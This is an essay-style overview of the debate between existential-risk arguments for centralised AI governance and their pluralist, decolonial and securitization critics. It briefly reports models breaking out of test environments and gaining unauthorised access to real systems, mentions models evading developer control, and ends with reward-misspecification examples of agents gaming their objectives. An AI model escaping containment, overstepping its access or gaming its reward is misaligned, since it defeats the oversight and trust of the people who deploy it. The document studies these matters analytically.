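# Existential-risk arguments for centralised AI governance, and the pluralist and decolonial alternatives

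## What the dispute is about

Many artificial intelligence (AI) researchers, company leaders and public officials warn that advanced AI could kill everyone, or leave humanity permanently without control of its own future. Some of them conclude that a few bodies, such as a national licensing agency, a treaty organisation or a small group of firms, should make the binding decisions about the most powerful systems. This is called centralised governance. Its critics hold varied views, but they all suspect that whoever defines the danger will also write the rules. They add that AI already harms people, including workers under automated surveillance and those misjudged by biased software, and that talk of extinction draws attention away from them. They propose instead citizens' assemblies, many overlapping institutions, Indigenous peoples' control of their own data, or governance that starts from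 the needs of particular people.

How dangerous AI is and who should make decisions about it are separate questions, though people often argue as if answering one settled the other. Someone can believe the risk of extinction is real and still want citizens to make the final decisions, or find it far-fetched and still want a strong national regulator.

### Terms

Nick Bostrom's 2002 paper *Existential Risks* gave what became the standard definition of an existential risk, one whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Bostrom, a philosopher, sorted risks by scope (personal, local or global) and by intensity (endurable if the victims can recover, terminal if they can't). Existential risks are both global and terminal. This excludes a genocide, which is terminal but local, and a conventional world war, which is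 global but endurable. One of Bostrom's examples of an existential risk is a superintelligent machine that is asked to solve a mathematical problem and turns all the matter in the solar system into a device for calculating the answer.

Much of what was later disputed already appears in Bostrom's paper. It counts the loss of humanity's "potential" as an existential disaster even if humanity survives, so someone has to judge what that potential is. For Bostrom, it included developing into a technologically transformed "posthumanity". He described the worst wars and plagues of the past as "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life" for the species as a whole. He also argued that nobody can manage existential risks by trial and error, because there is no second try, and that respect for national sovereignty does not excuse a failure to act against them.

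Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI of roughly human-level breadth. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) tried to make this measurable by defining AGI as an AI that can "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a ..." and scoring systems on ten equally weighted abilities taken from psychological tests for people. An example would be a single system that could reason through a new problem, follow a film, hold a conversation and remember next month what it learned today, all as well as a university graduate. On this scale OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, reached 27% and its GPT-5, from 2025, reached 57%, with a zero for storing new long-term memories. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has spoken more loosely of a system that can do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". A position paper, *AI Must Embrace Specialization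 via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), rejects both definitions on the ground that human cognition is not general.

Superintelligence is a hypothesised AI that outperforms humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. A system that surpassed the best mathematicians, engineers, strategists and negotiators at their own work would qualify, but a chess program that beats every grandmaster does not, because it does only one thing. The economist E. Glen Weyl of Microsoft Research does not accept this picture of a single machine. According to Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence* (2025), he holds that superintelligence is collective and has existed for thousands of years. On that view, the task is to organise something people already live inside rather than wait to contain a future arrival.

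A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of general capability at a given time, as GPT-4 was in early 2023. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) defined the term more narrowly for regulation, as a highly capable foundation model (one trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks) that *could* have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon or evading human control. They chose "could" so that safeguards would apply before anyone knows what a model can do, but they conceded that the definition was too imprecise to write into law. California's legislators solved that problem in 2025 by setting a threshold of more than 10^26 computing operations in training, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025).

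How risk is defined affects what a law covers. *California SB 53* (2025) lists a model evading its developer's control among the events that can make up a "catastrophic risk", but excludes risks from lawful activity of the federal government.

### From Good's machine to the 2023 statement

The British mathematician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, supplied the argument on which most later warnings build. If a machine could far surpass any human at every intellectual activity, it could also design better machines, since designing machines is an intellectual activity. Those machines could design better ones still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make". He also opened the paper by claiming that human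 survival depends on building one early.

Over the following decades, writers such as Vernor Vinge and Ray Kurzweil popularised the explosion, and a small community around Eliezer Yudkowsky worked out reasons why it might go badly. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought those reasons to a wide readership. Its best-known comparison is that humanity's fate could come to depend on a machine, just as the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas. Miles Brundage (2015), reviewing the book for the journal *Futures*, found it clearer, more rigorous and more comprehensive than anything before it. James O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork, objects in his December 2025 essay *The Politics Of Superintelligence* that the book contained no technical AI research and made speculation look scientific by classifying it. He grants that the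 tradition behind the book clarified real questions about control.

By 2023, leaders of AI companies were voicing the worry too. In March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority "alongside other societal ...". More than 350 people signed it initially, according to Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning*. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared computing's Turing Award for their work on neural networks, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Yann LeCun, who shared the award with them and led AI research at Meta at the time, had not signed when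 The New York Times published *AI Poses Risk of Extinction, Industry Leaders Warn* (2023) that day.

In a forum post, *Statement on AI extinction signed by AGI labs, top academics*, the organisers said they hoped to move the subject further into the "Overton window", the range of ideas that people can raise in public without seeming eccentric. In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the centre's director, Dan Hendrycks, called for "global action" on the scale of past cooperation against nuclear war, and also for attention to harms that people already feel. But the signatories endorsed only the one-sentence statement, which names no agency, licence or treaty, so an argument from that warning to central control needs further premises.

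Critics responded the same day. In Vice's *AI CEOs Say AI Poses 'Risk of Extinction'*, Sasha Luccioni of the AI company Hugging Face called the comparison misleading because pandemics and climate change are hurting millions of people now. (The signatories had mentioned nuclear war, not climate change.) She also saw an attempt by firms like OpenAI to control the narrative. The linguist Emily Bender called the statement a "media stunt" that made the technology look more powerful than it was and drew attention away from biased systems, exploited workers and stolen data. The computer scientist Deborah Raji asked why something has to threaten extinction to matter. The timing added to the suspicion, because a week earlier OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had warned that the company might leave the European Union over its draft AI law.

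These objections combine a charge about the signatories' motives with a charge about the warning's effect. The charge about motive fits the executives better than some of the other signatories, such as the climate writer Bill McKibben or the former UN disarmament chief Angela Kane, who had no AI models to sell. No leaders from Meta signed, although the company had models to promote. The charge about effect does not depend on motive, because even a sincere warning can draw attention from other things. Hendrycks also replied to that charge, saying that societies can manage several risks at once.

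### Three things people mean by centralisation

Expertise is centralised when a narrow group holds epistemic authority, the standing to say what is known, what counts as a risk and who counts as an expert. In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) refer to this when they write that Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark favour "expert-led" governance at the expense of democratic deliberation.

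National regulatory power is centralised when a government gives one or a few agencies the authority to permit, forbid or set conditions on AI. Anderljung and colleagues considered a supervisory authority that could punish developers who break safety standards, and licences for deploying frontier models and perhaps for developing them. They wanted a wide range of interested parties to help write the standards, so even this proposal for strong national powers does not rely on the expertise of only a few.

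Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, defined the centralisation of international control as the extent to which a single global institution houses the coordination, oversight or regulation of a set of AI issues. Trade, under the World Trade Organization, is near the centralised end of their spectrum, and environmental policy, with its hundreds of separate agreements, is much nearer the other. They found that a central body gains political weight and spares poorer states the cost of attending many forums, but is slow to set up and hard to reform, and gives lobbyists a single target. They warned that "locking-in an inadequate structure may pose a fate worse than fragmentation."

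Each of these can exist without the others. A scientific panel could assess the evidence for every government and have no power to forbid anything. California regulates frontier developers without the backing of a world body. Governments could give a treaty organisation final authority over very large training runs while each still consulted its own scientists, who disagreed among themselves, and left everyday uses of AI to dozens of regulators.

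Some proposals combine central enforcement with wider consent. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute launched a call to prohibit superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and strong public support. Chase Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, quotes Bengio asking that the public have "a much stronger say" in these decisions. Such a prohibition would need powerful enforcement, but scientists alone could not lift it.

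### The critics' four claims

O'Sullivan's essay states nearly the whole critical thesis. The thesis is easier to judge in four parts, because any one of them could be true while the others are false.

The distraction claim is that talk of existential risk draws concern, money or regulation away from harms AI already causes. O'Sullivan's examples of neglected people include Amazon warehouse workers whose movements an algorithm dictates and the people, mostly in poorer countries, who view violent and abusive material so that AI systems can learn to filter it. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, made the same complaint in June 2023, describing talk of existential risk as a "ghost story" that hijacks attention. The effects on concern, money and regulation need to be checked separately, because the public might keep worrying about surveillance even if grants for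 studying it disappeared.

The claim about epistemic authority is that presenting AI as above all a threat to survival lets a small circle decide what the risks are. In O'Sullivan's words, company leaders become "indispensable intermediaries between civilization and its potential destroyer". Every technical field has experts, so this is a problem only if the circle is narrower than the subject warrants. Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) argued that it is too narrow in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, their response to the March letter. They agreed with the letter that unelected technology leaders should not make such decisions, and added that academics dependent on Silicon Valley money should not either. They wanted migrants, gig workers, artists and others whom AI systems affect most to have a say.

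The claim about regulatory authority is that the framing shifts the power to make rules towards a few agencies and firms. Security scholars' theory of securitization describes how this could happen. Once an issue comes to count as a threat to survival, exceptional measures seem justified. But giving power to agencies is different from giving it to firms. A licensing agency that can stop a company from releasing a model takes power from that company, unless the company captures the agency and bends the rules to its own advantage. Anderljung and colleagues proposed government powers because they doubted that firms would restrain themselves, while O'Sullivan expects an incompatible outcome in which firms face minimal regulation and gain authority.

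The last claim is that other arrangements would govern AI better. O'Sullivan points to Indigenous data governance, worker-controlled data trusts and citizens' assemblies with real authority over uses such as facial recognition. Neither proving nor disproving the distraction claim would settle this one. Assessing it requires comparing these arrangements with centralised governance and choosing a standard for the comparison, because an assembly might settle a city's policy on police cameras very well but have no means of stopping a dangerous training run on another continent.

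### Who is arguing

Existential-risk proponents, such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think AI could end or permanently disempower humanity and want to strictly limit or halt its development. Accelerationists, such as the investor Marc Andreessen, think faster technological progress is the main source of human welfare and that most regulation threatens it. Critics of present harms, such as Timnit Gebru's Distributed AI Research Institute, are most concerned with surveillance, discrimination and exploited labour, and want to hold companies accountable for them. Pluralists, such as Weyl, want many communities and institutions to share decisions about AI. Decolonial scholars trace AI's inequalities to coloniality, the hierarchies of power and knowledge that outlasted colonial rule, and want to undo those hierarchies.

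The camps overlap. Audrey Tang, a prominent pluralist who was then Taiwan's digital minister, signed the 2023 statement, as did Marian Croak, who ran Google's centre for responsible AI. Divya Siddarth of the Collective Intelligence Project, which works on public participation in AI, co-wrote *Frontier AI Regulation*, though being listed as an author did not imply agreement with every claim. Luke Kemp, who helped set out the case against a badly designed world body, worked at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. In March 2026 The Elders (2026), a group of former leaders, published a declaration by AI experts, Nobel laureates and former heads of government that addressed chemical, biological and nuclear dangers alongside discrimination, mass surveillance and data centres' water use.

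People's views on AI risk do not reliably predict their views on who should control AI. Accelerationists and pluralists both distrust central authority, for nearly opposite reasons, and many critics of AI's present harms want more binding regulation than exists now.

### What kinds of evidence there are

| Evidence | What it can test | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Close reading of manifestos and policy papers | Whom writers treat as experts, and which remedies they favour | Whether anyone in power acted on the text |
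| Counts of publications, citations and grants | Epistemic authority; distraction of money | What funders would have supported otherwise |
| Survey experiments | Distraction of public concern | Effects on legislators, funders and agencies |
| Opinion surveys | Whom the public wants in charge | Whether those people would govern well |
| Records of laws and company decisions | Regulatory authority; distraction of regulation | Whether warnings of extinction caused the decision |
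| Trials of alternatives | Whether other arrangements work at the scale of the trial | Whether they would work against extreme risks |

Oldenburg and Papyshev closely read and compared one manifesto-style text from each of three camps. They found that each text narrows the range of policies its readers are likely to consider. With only one text per camp, they could not establish how common the views in these texts are or whether those views led to any law.

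Survey experiments can better test whether attention to existential risk distracts people from current harms. According to the review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), Hoes and Gilardi found that people who read about existential risk became more worried about catastrophe and no less worried about current harms. This is evidence against distraction in individuals, but it doesn't show whether funding or official agendas have shifted. An earlier essay, *Attention on existential risk from AI likely hasn't distracted from current harms from AI*, draws on evidence from policies, web searches, the online followings of AI ethics advocates, funding and the history of environmentalism. Its writer considers none of the five conclusive alone, and came to think it more useful to debate how large the various risks are than to debate distraction.

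The claim about alternatives is the hardest to test, because no trial can include the outcome that matters most to existential-risk proponents. Bostrom's point about trial and error applies equally to central control. No licensing agency or world body has a record of preventing extinction by AI, so the case for either must rely on analogies with other dangers.

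## How a warning of extinction can shift authority, according to critics

A frightening forecast does not by itself give anyone power. Doctors have warned about antibiotic resistance for decades without gaining control over farming or trade. Critics of existential-risk arguments therefore have to explain how a warning about AI comes to benefit the people who issue it. O'Sullivan argues that the warning makes those people seem indispensable, that a belief in the inevitability of superintelligence removes the question of whether to build it, and that urgency makes public deliberation seem like a luxury. Security scholars have a more general theory of this process, which also covers wars, terrorism and epidemics.

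### From warning to authority

If a machine might kill everyone, people will want someone who understands it to take charge, and many of the people who know frontier models best work for the companies that build them. O'Sullivan's main example is Sam Altman, who warns that AI is dangerous but insists that OpenAI must keep building it because, as O'Sullivan reads him, he thinks somebody less responsible would otherwise get there first. Companies reason the same way about one another and about China, until building quickly seems like the safe choice and caution seems reckless.

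The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* describes a similar shift in who counts as an expert. People with technical skills become authorities on medicine or schools, while nurses and parents have to fight for a say in how hospitals and classrooms use AI. The institute blames the promise of AGI at least as much as the fear of it. A company that promises to cure cancer, for example, can displace doctors' judgement without mentioning extinction.

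Working closely with a dangerous technology is also a poor qualification for controlling it. A government that believed the warning could conclude that it should trust the AI companies least of all, and close them down. The companies become indispensable only if someone is bound to build the AI anyway, so their authority depends largely on whether people believe that.

O'Sullivan thinks executives manufacture this sense of inevitability. When they say nobody can stop progress, he writes, "what they mean is, you can't stop us". Once people accept that AGI is coming, the only questions left are who should build it first and how carefully. Investors put in money because AGI seems near, researchers follow the money, and governments avoid regulating for fear of handicapping their own firms, all of which brings AGI nearer. He thinks vocabulary also makes AGI seem inevitable. People who talk about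 "alignment", the problem of making AI systems do what people want, are assuming that superhuman AI will exist and that the difficulty is technical rather than political.

States have sometimes given up a technology. Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, recall that the United States tried to lengthen the monsoon during the Vietnam War to disrupt enemy supply lines. A 1976 convention prohibited hostile uses of such techniques and seems to have curtailed research into them. But weather modification never promised profits like AI's, so AI would probably be much harder to give up.

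O'Sullivan also notes that researchers have promised human-level AI "in a couple of decades" since the middle of the twentieth century. That record is a reason to distrust confident dates, but it doesn't prove today's forecasts wrong. If belief in AGI does attract the money and talent that produce it, the belief becomes more accurate as it spreads. Since he published the essay in December 2025, there have also been relevant incidents. According to PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced in the summer of 2026 that their models had broken out of testing environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Neither incident came close to threatening humanity, but they make it harder to call loss of control purely theoretical.

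Urgency affects who gets to take part. If extinction is at stake, O'Sullivan writes, public deliberation becomes "a luxury we cannot afford". Citizens hear that the technical questions are beyond them and that slowing down would be irresponsible in a global race, so they learn to leave the decisions to engineers. But the signatories of the March 2023 letter used the same urgency to call for a pause. O'Sullivan himself suggests making developers demonstrate safety before deployment and limiting the most dangerous research by international agreement, which many of the people he criticises also want. He disagrees with them mainly about who should decide and how much attention AI's other harms deserve.

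OpenAI's history fits his theory poorly. In November 2023 the company's board tried to dismiss Altman over concerns about his candour. Employees threatened to leave, Microsoft, which had invested billions, offered to hire them, and within days Altman was back and most of the directors who had opposed him were gone. O'Sullivan concludes that the dispute was about profit and never about saving humanity. But those directors were formally responsible for protecting the company's mission, and they lost to the people who controlled the money and the staff, so the job of guarding humanity gave them very little authority. Companies may therefore hold their power for other reasons and would keep it even if they stopped talking about extinction.

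His evidence is a history of ideas and a reading of what executives say. It can show that warnings would be useful to the people who make them, but not that the warnings are false. A company that sells smoke alarms gains from the fear of fire, but fire is still a real danger. When people have an interest in the warnings they give, that is a good reason to look for evidence from people who don't share that interest.

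### Securitization and the 2023 statement

In the 1990s Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and other scholars of the Copenhagen School developed a theory of how an issue becomes a matter of security. The number of deaths does not determine whether an issue is treated this way. Road accidents kill far more Americans than terrorists do in almost any year, but only terrorism has led to mass surveillance and detention without trial.

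In their theory, an actor with enough standing declares that something valuable faces a threat to its survival, and asks an audience to accept extraordinary measures that would normally break the rules of politics. If the audience refuses, the attempt fails. Max (2025), in *High vs. Low AGI*, gives an example that was still undecided when he wrote. American officials describe Europe's reliance on Chinese AI hardware as a security threat, but European firms that have had good experience with that hardware may not believe them.

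Cremer and Kemp use the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001 as a warning about emergency powers. That response has every part that the theory requires, while the 2023 *Statement on AI Risk* lacks at least one.

| Part of the theory | The United States after September 2001 | The 2023 statement |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | The president and senior officials | AI researchers, company executives and others |
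| Threat | Further terrorist attacks | Extinction caused by AI |
| Object to be protected | The American nation | Humanity |
| Audience | Congress and the public | Governments and the public, by implication |
| Extraordinary measures | The Patriot Act, passed within 45 days, which allowed indefinite detention of migrants without prosecution | None |

In the theory's terms, the signatories made at most an opening move. The two dangers they used as comparisons have also affected authority differently. The danger of nuclear war led the United States to let the president alone order a nuclear attack, an arrangement Elaine Scarry calls "thermonuclear monarchy". Pandemics have led to lockdowns, but also to vaccination programmes and health agencies that legislatures fund and supervise in the usual way.

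Securitization theory is about how people come to treat something as a security matter. The danger can be real, although people sometimes use "securitization" to mean exaggeration. If astronomers found an asteroid heading for Earth, a president might declare an emergency, win public support and override planning laws to build rockets. This case would have an entry in every row of the table, even though the threat is real.

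### Threats, risks and ordinary politics

The statement begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI", and the word "risk" may matter. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, distinguish a threat, which looms and leads directly to harm, from a risk, which concerns the conditions that make future harm possible. A model copying itself across the world's servers would be a threat, while the lack of a reliable way to shut such a model down would be a risk.

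Each way of describing AI justifies different actions. Someone who calls it a threat is asking for immediate defence, and could justify cutting power to data centres or banning research overnight. Someone who calls it a risk is asking for precautions, such as testing models before release, making companies report accidents and paying for long-term inspections. In ordinary politics, AI has no automatic priority. Legislators weigh its dangers against jobs, costs and freedoms, courts hear lawsuits, unions bargain over workplace surveillance, and the losers can try again after the next election.

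Some scholars thought that risk had become the new form of security, extending emergency measures to dangers that were only hypothetical. In *Securitisation and 'riskification'*, Corry treated risk as a logic separate from security, using climate politics as the case. But he and Hobson warn that governments that manage risks with the urgency they bring to threats could end up with security measures that apply everywhere and never expire, because some condition that makes a future catastrophe possible will always exist, even after a particular threat has passed.

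*Politics for the day after tomorrow* (2012) examined how people discuss cutting emissions, adapting to climate change and its security consequences. It found that apocalyptic images were common but "rarely result in exceptional or extraordinary measures", and mostly advanced routine risk management instead. This counts against the fear that talk of extinction leads to emergency rule. It fits better with a milder version of the critics' argument, because the study also found that apocalyptic language helped to legitimise those managing the risks. On this evidence, warnings about AI would be more likely to produce evaluators, reporting duties and permanent agencies, which legislatures can reform or abolish, than suspended constitutions.

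The comparison with climate change is imperfect, because emergency measures against AI would be much easier to impose. Stopping climate change means altering how billions of people travel, eat and heat their homes, while a government could halt the training of frontier models by acting against a handful of companies.

### Humanity or the nation

Scholars speak of macrosecuritization when the object to be protected is larger than a state, such as a civilisation, a religion or, in the 2023 statement, the whole of humanity. Nathan Sears studied why macrosecuritization so often fails in his 2022 dissertation at the University of Toronto. He found that it succeeds or fails mainly according to whether the great powers agree or are rivals, according to the abstract included in *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)* (Lecavalier, 2023).

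Sears argues that protecting humanity and protecting the nation are competing security goals. A government that is protecting humanity has reason to accept mutual restraint, but one that is protecting the nation looks for an advantage over its rivals and starts to see restraint as weakness. His historical cases include nuclear weapons, biological weapons, the ozone layer and global warming. After the Second World War, scientists and diplomats proposed international control of atomic energy, but each side came to fear losing an arms race more than it feared the weapons. The plan failed and an arms race followed. On the ozone layer, the great powers agreed that everyone was in danger, and they acted.

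This thesis warrants caution for three reasons. Rivalry between great powers could cause both the talk of national security and the failure to cooperate, in which case changing the talk would achieve little. The successes may also have involved easier problems, since manufacturers could find substitutes for most of the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, whereas no government had a substitute for the atomic bomb. Finally, Sears defined macrosecuritization failure partly as failure to produce an adequate response, so citing such a failure as proof that the response was inadequate would be circular, and the evidence has to come from the cases themselves.

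The thesis also fits awkwardly with O'Sullivan's argument, because Sears wanted states to do more to treat humanity's survival as a matter of security. Hobson and Corry admire his work but worry about what would happen if states did so. European empires committed many of their crimes in the name of civilisation and excluded the people they called savages from "humanity". Somebody has to decide what humanity's interest is and what may be done to protect it, and Hobson and Corry see a danger that "a global security elite" working within the existing hierarchy of states would make those decisions.

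A dispute in 2024 drew on Sears's thesis. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published an essay, *Situational Awareness*, which argued that AGI was plausible by 2027, that the American government would run its development much as it had run the Manhattan Project, and that the United States had to stay ahead of China. He also wrote that perhaps a few hundred people, most of them in San Francisco and the AI laboratories, understood what was coming. This closely matches the claim to special knowledge that O'Sullivan describes.

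One critic counted 31 mentions of "national security" in Aschenbrenner's essay and six of "humanity". The critic read him as treating China as the main danger, since he lay awake worrying that China would steal an American model on the eve of an intelligence explosion. Drawing on Sears, the critic argued that such an essay helps start the race it predicts. Aschenbrenner had said that a lead of a year or two would let the United States slow down and make its systems safe. But governments that think they are racing find it hard to stop. The Manhattan Project, for example, continued after Germany's bomb programme had failed.

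Aschenbrenner's defenders replied that international cooperation isn't necessarily achievable just because it would be better. That is a fair point, and counting words can't refute it. His dismissal of a pause in a single phrase was less convincing, because his own forecast made a pause look easier. If building AGI is so expensive that only a government could do it, very few governments would have to agree to stop.

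The AI Now Institute argues that existential-risk arguments in general feed the arms race, because people who hear that AI is immensely powerful will want to keep it from China. Sears's distinction suggests that this depends on the content of the warning. A country's leaders have a reason to want AI first if they think it is a weapon they could control, but not if they think nobody could control it. Even then, they might doubt that their rivals agree.

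### When the response does the harm

Cremer and Kemp worry more about sincere people doing damage than about hypocrisy. They take the idea of response risk from climate science, where assessors count a remedy's possible harms among the risks. For example, spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere might cool the planet, but if a war then destroyed the spraying system, temperatures would rise rapidly. Cremer and Kemp ask whether studying existential risk could do harm in the same way.

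The critics worry mainly about the "Stomp Reflex", their term for governments' tendency to use a crisis to extend their authority and then keep the new powers. Nuclear weapons are the closest precedent. The American government gave the president sole authority to launch them and kept much about them secret. In the critics' view, this secrecy did little to stop the weapons spreading but considerably weakened democratic control. They also cite a study of natural disasters, which found that more people died where governments used more emergency provisions, after allowing for the size and severity of the disaster. That is suggestive, but governments may use more powers because things are already going badly in ways the researchers didn't measure.

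The critics' most striking example comes from a 2019 paper in which Bostrom considered the possibility that someone will invent a technology so destructive and easy to use that civilisation could not survive it without far stronger policing. He described a world in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, and officials can send police or drones when they see something suspicious. Much of this depended on such a technology existing, but Cremer and Kemp point out that he listed real-time worldwide surveillance under "Policy Implications". They also point out that the armies, powerful states and large technology firms that run surveillance systems are often the ones creating the dangers.

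These critics trace the willingness to consider such measures to a set of values they call the techno-utopian approach. It combines transhumanism, the view that developing enhanced posthuman beings is valuable; total utilitarianism, the view that we should maximise the sum of well-being; and strong longtermism, the view that the far future deserves great weight. Together, these values can make a tiny reduction in extinction risk seem enormously valuable. Suppose there is a 1% chance that 10^54 people will one day live if humanity survives. Reducing the risk of extinction by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point, or 10^-20, is then worth 10^54 × 10^-2 × 10^-20 = 10^32 lives in expectation. Anyone who takes the calculation literally could justify sacrificing all of the roughly 8 × 10^9 people alive today for such a reduction.

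Most people would reject that conclusion, and Cremer and Kemp argue that a field speaking for humanity shouldn't depend on values few people share. They concede that being unrepresentative does not make a view wrong, and that nearly every moral theory counts extinction as bad. This limits their objection, because someone who cares only about people now alive, and thinks AI might kill them, has reason enough to support strong precautions.

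Cremer and Kemp's other criticism is less accurate now than when they made it. Bostrom's definition counts a permanent end to technological progress as an existential catastrophe. Cremer and Kemp said this left his followers to choose between building dangerous machines under surveillance and suffering the catastrophe they feared, and that the field rarely asked how to stop dangerous developments. Existential-risk proponents now often ask that question, as the call to prohibit superintelligence shows. Cremer and Kemp proposed putting risky decisions before assemblies of ordinary citizens, which could just as easily decide whether to halt development.

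### The TESCREAL thesis

Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. These overlapping movements expect technology to transform or replace humanity, or try to work out how to do the most good over very long periods. In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary from Gebru's institute, DAIR, they argue that the ideals behind much of the pursuit of AGI are "rooted in the Anglo-American eugenics tradition of the twentieth century".

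Eugenicists ranked people by intelligence and wanted to breed better ones. Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism", was a leading eugenicist. Gebru and Torres think that the old prejudices survive in the movement to build AGI, where developers produce systems that harm marginalised people and concentrate power. In their view, talk of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" lets those developers avoid accountability. According to TIME, they also argue that these ideologies make followers inclined to tolerate almost any means of reaching safe AI.

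The disreputable history of an idea cannot disprove a claim about what machines will do. Francis Galton and Karl Pearson promoted eugenics while developing much of modern statistics, and correlation coefficients still work. Such a history is a good reason to look for unexamined assumptions, such as the idea that intelligence is a single quantity on which minds can be ranked. Whether a highly capable system would resist being switched off is a separate question, and engineers can partly test it.

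The grouping also includes people who want opposite things. Some accelerationists want AGI as fast as possible, while many of those who fear it want to stop its development. Torres replies that the two sides' visions of the future are "more or less identical". That may be true of their hopes for the distant future, but the difference matters a great deal to a legislator deciding on a moratorium. Some people who issue the warning don't belong in the grouping at all. Bill McKibben, who signed the 2023 statement, had written a book against human genetic enhancement.

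They also argue, without relying on the history, that nobody can build a system for safety if its uses are undefined (summarised by Jaiswal, 2025, in *The TESCREAL Bundle*). Engineers can test a bridge for the loads it will carry or a drug for the disease it treats, but a machine meant to do everything has no such specification. If this is right, it is a reason not to build AGI, and people worried about extinction could adopt the argument unchanged.

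### The criticism of autumn 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic after four months. In a post on X, quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he wrote that AI's developers sincerely think it could wipe out humanity before 2030, and that this was "not a marketing stunt". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed and put the chance at more than 10% within a decade. Within a week Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk had joined calls to slow AI development.

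Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, thought it suspicious that the executives' warnings came as opposition to data centres was growing across party lines and new bans on AI in classrooms were appearing. She declined to guess what the executives believed, but said that talk of existential risk was "highly convenient" for them whatever their motives. She expected the same people to profit from AI and from investment in making it safe. But she acknowledged that AI companies' shares had fallen during the alarm, which would be surprising if the warnings were a sales pitch. A call to slow down would also do the companies some harm if anyone acted on it, so whether it was convenient depends on what came of it.

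In October, the science writer Philip Ball made a case closer to O'Sullivan's in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*. He complained that journalists had hardly asked where the claims came from, because they assumed that the technology's makers must know best. He thinks the AI industry has been allowed to set the terms of debate, and that the real answer to its warnings is "not about the numbers or probabilities, but the framing". Ball is right that building a system does not make someone an authority on the fate of civilisation. Still, if Hubinger's figure is anywhere near correct, the risk is unacceptable however it is framed, so someone has to say whether the figure is correct. Geoffrey Hinton, who had left Google in 2023 to speak more freely, called it "not unreasonable".

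Coxon is a poor example of an insider gaining authority. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he argued that private companies should not be making this decision alone, and he left the industry altogether. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that he still held equity in OpenAI, his previous employer, so he had some money at stake. It also reports that he left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, so he gave up more money by speaking when he did than he would have by waiting.

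Other writers turned the warning against the companies. In *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn't Exist*, Current Affairs asked why anyone should let "ruthless private companies" have such power over the future. The computer scientist Cal Newport treated Hubinger's estimate almost as a confession in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. Both reactions contradict the theory that warning of a danger makes the warner indispensable, since some readers responded by wanting to take the technology away from the people who gave the warning.

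In November, Luccioni and LaCroix's *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* (2026) restated the charge of hype as a theory of moral panic. In the sociologist Stanley Cohen's classic account, the press exaggerates a minor incident, public figures denounce a marginal group, experts propose remedies, and the new controls outlast the fear. Luccioni and LaCroix argue that the AI panic reverses this pattern, because the heads of AI companies spread fear of their own products. Saying that a product could destroy civilisation presents it as powerful, and therefore valuable. They think protesters can unintentionally make this worse, since a placard showing a killer robot also presents AI as a single, autonomous being.

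But executives who want little regulation have a strong reason to keep such fears quiet, because frightened voters ask for rules. Coxon said that many of them tone down their views for the press and are more afraid in private. That is only one man's account, but if the fears were hype, we would expect the opposite. An executive could also stress the technology's power to investors and its safety to legislators, so comparing what the same person tells each audience would be a better test than guessing at motives. Calling the fear a moral panic also assumes that it is out of proportion to the danger, which nobody can establish by studying who benefits from the fear.

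## The case that the urgency is warranted, and whether it requires central control

Whether fear of AI is proportionate depends on what AI systems are likely to do and whether people could recover from a mistake. Proponents of central control argue first that advanced AI could do permanent harm, and then that only a central authority could reliably prevent it.

### How a machine could do permanent harm

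Engineers train modern AI systems by rewarding them for doing well on some measure, rather than writing their goals in line by line. A system may learn to do well on the measure without doing what the engineers wanted. Thorstad (2026) gives examples in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. Researchers chose a bad reward for one simulated agent, rewarding it for leaving few visibly dry tomatoes, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. Others gave an agent a reasonable reward for opening chests with keys, but it still learned the wrong lesson, and in places with plenty of keys it collected them and ignored the chests.

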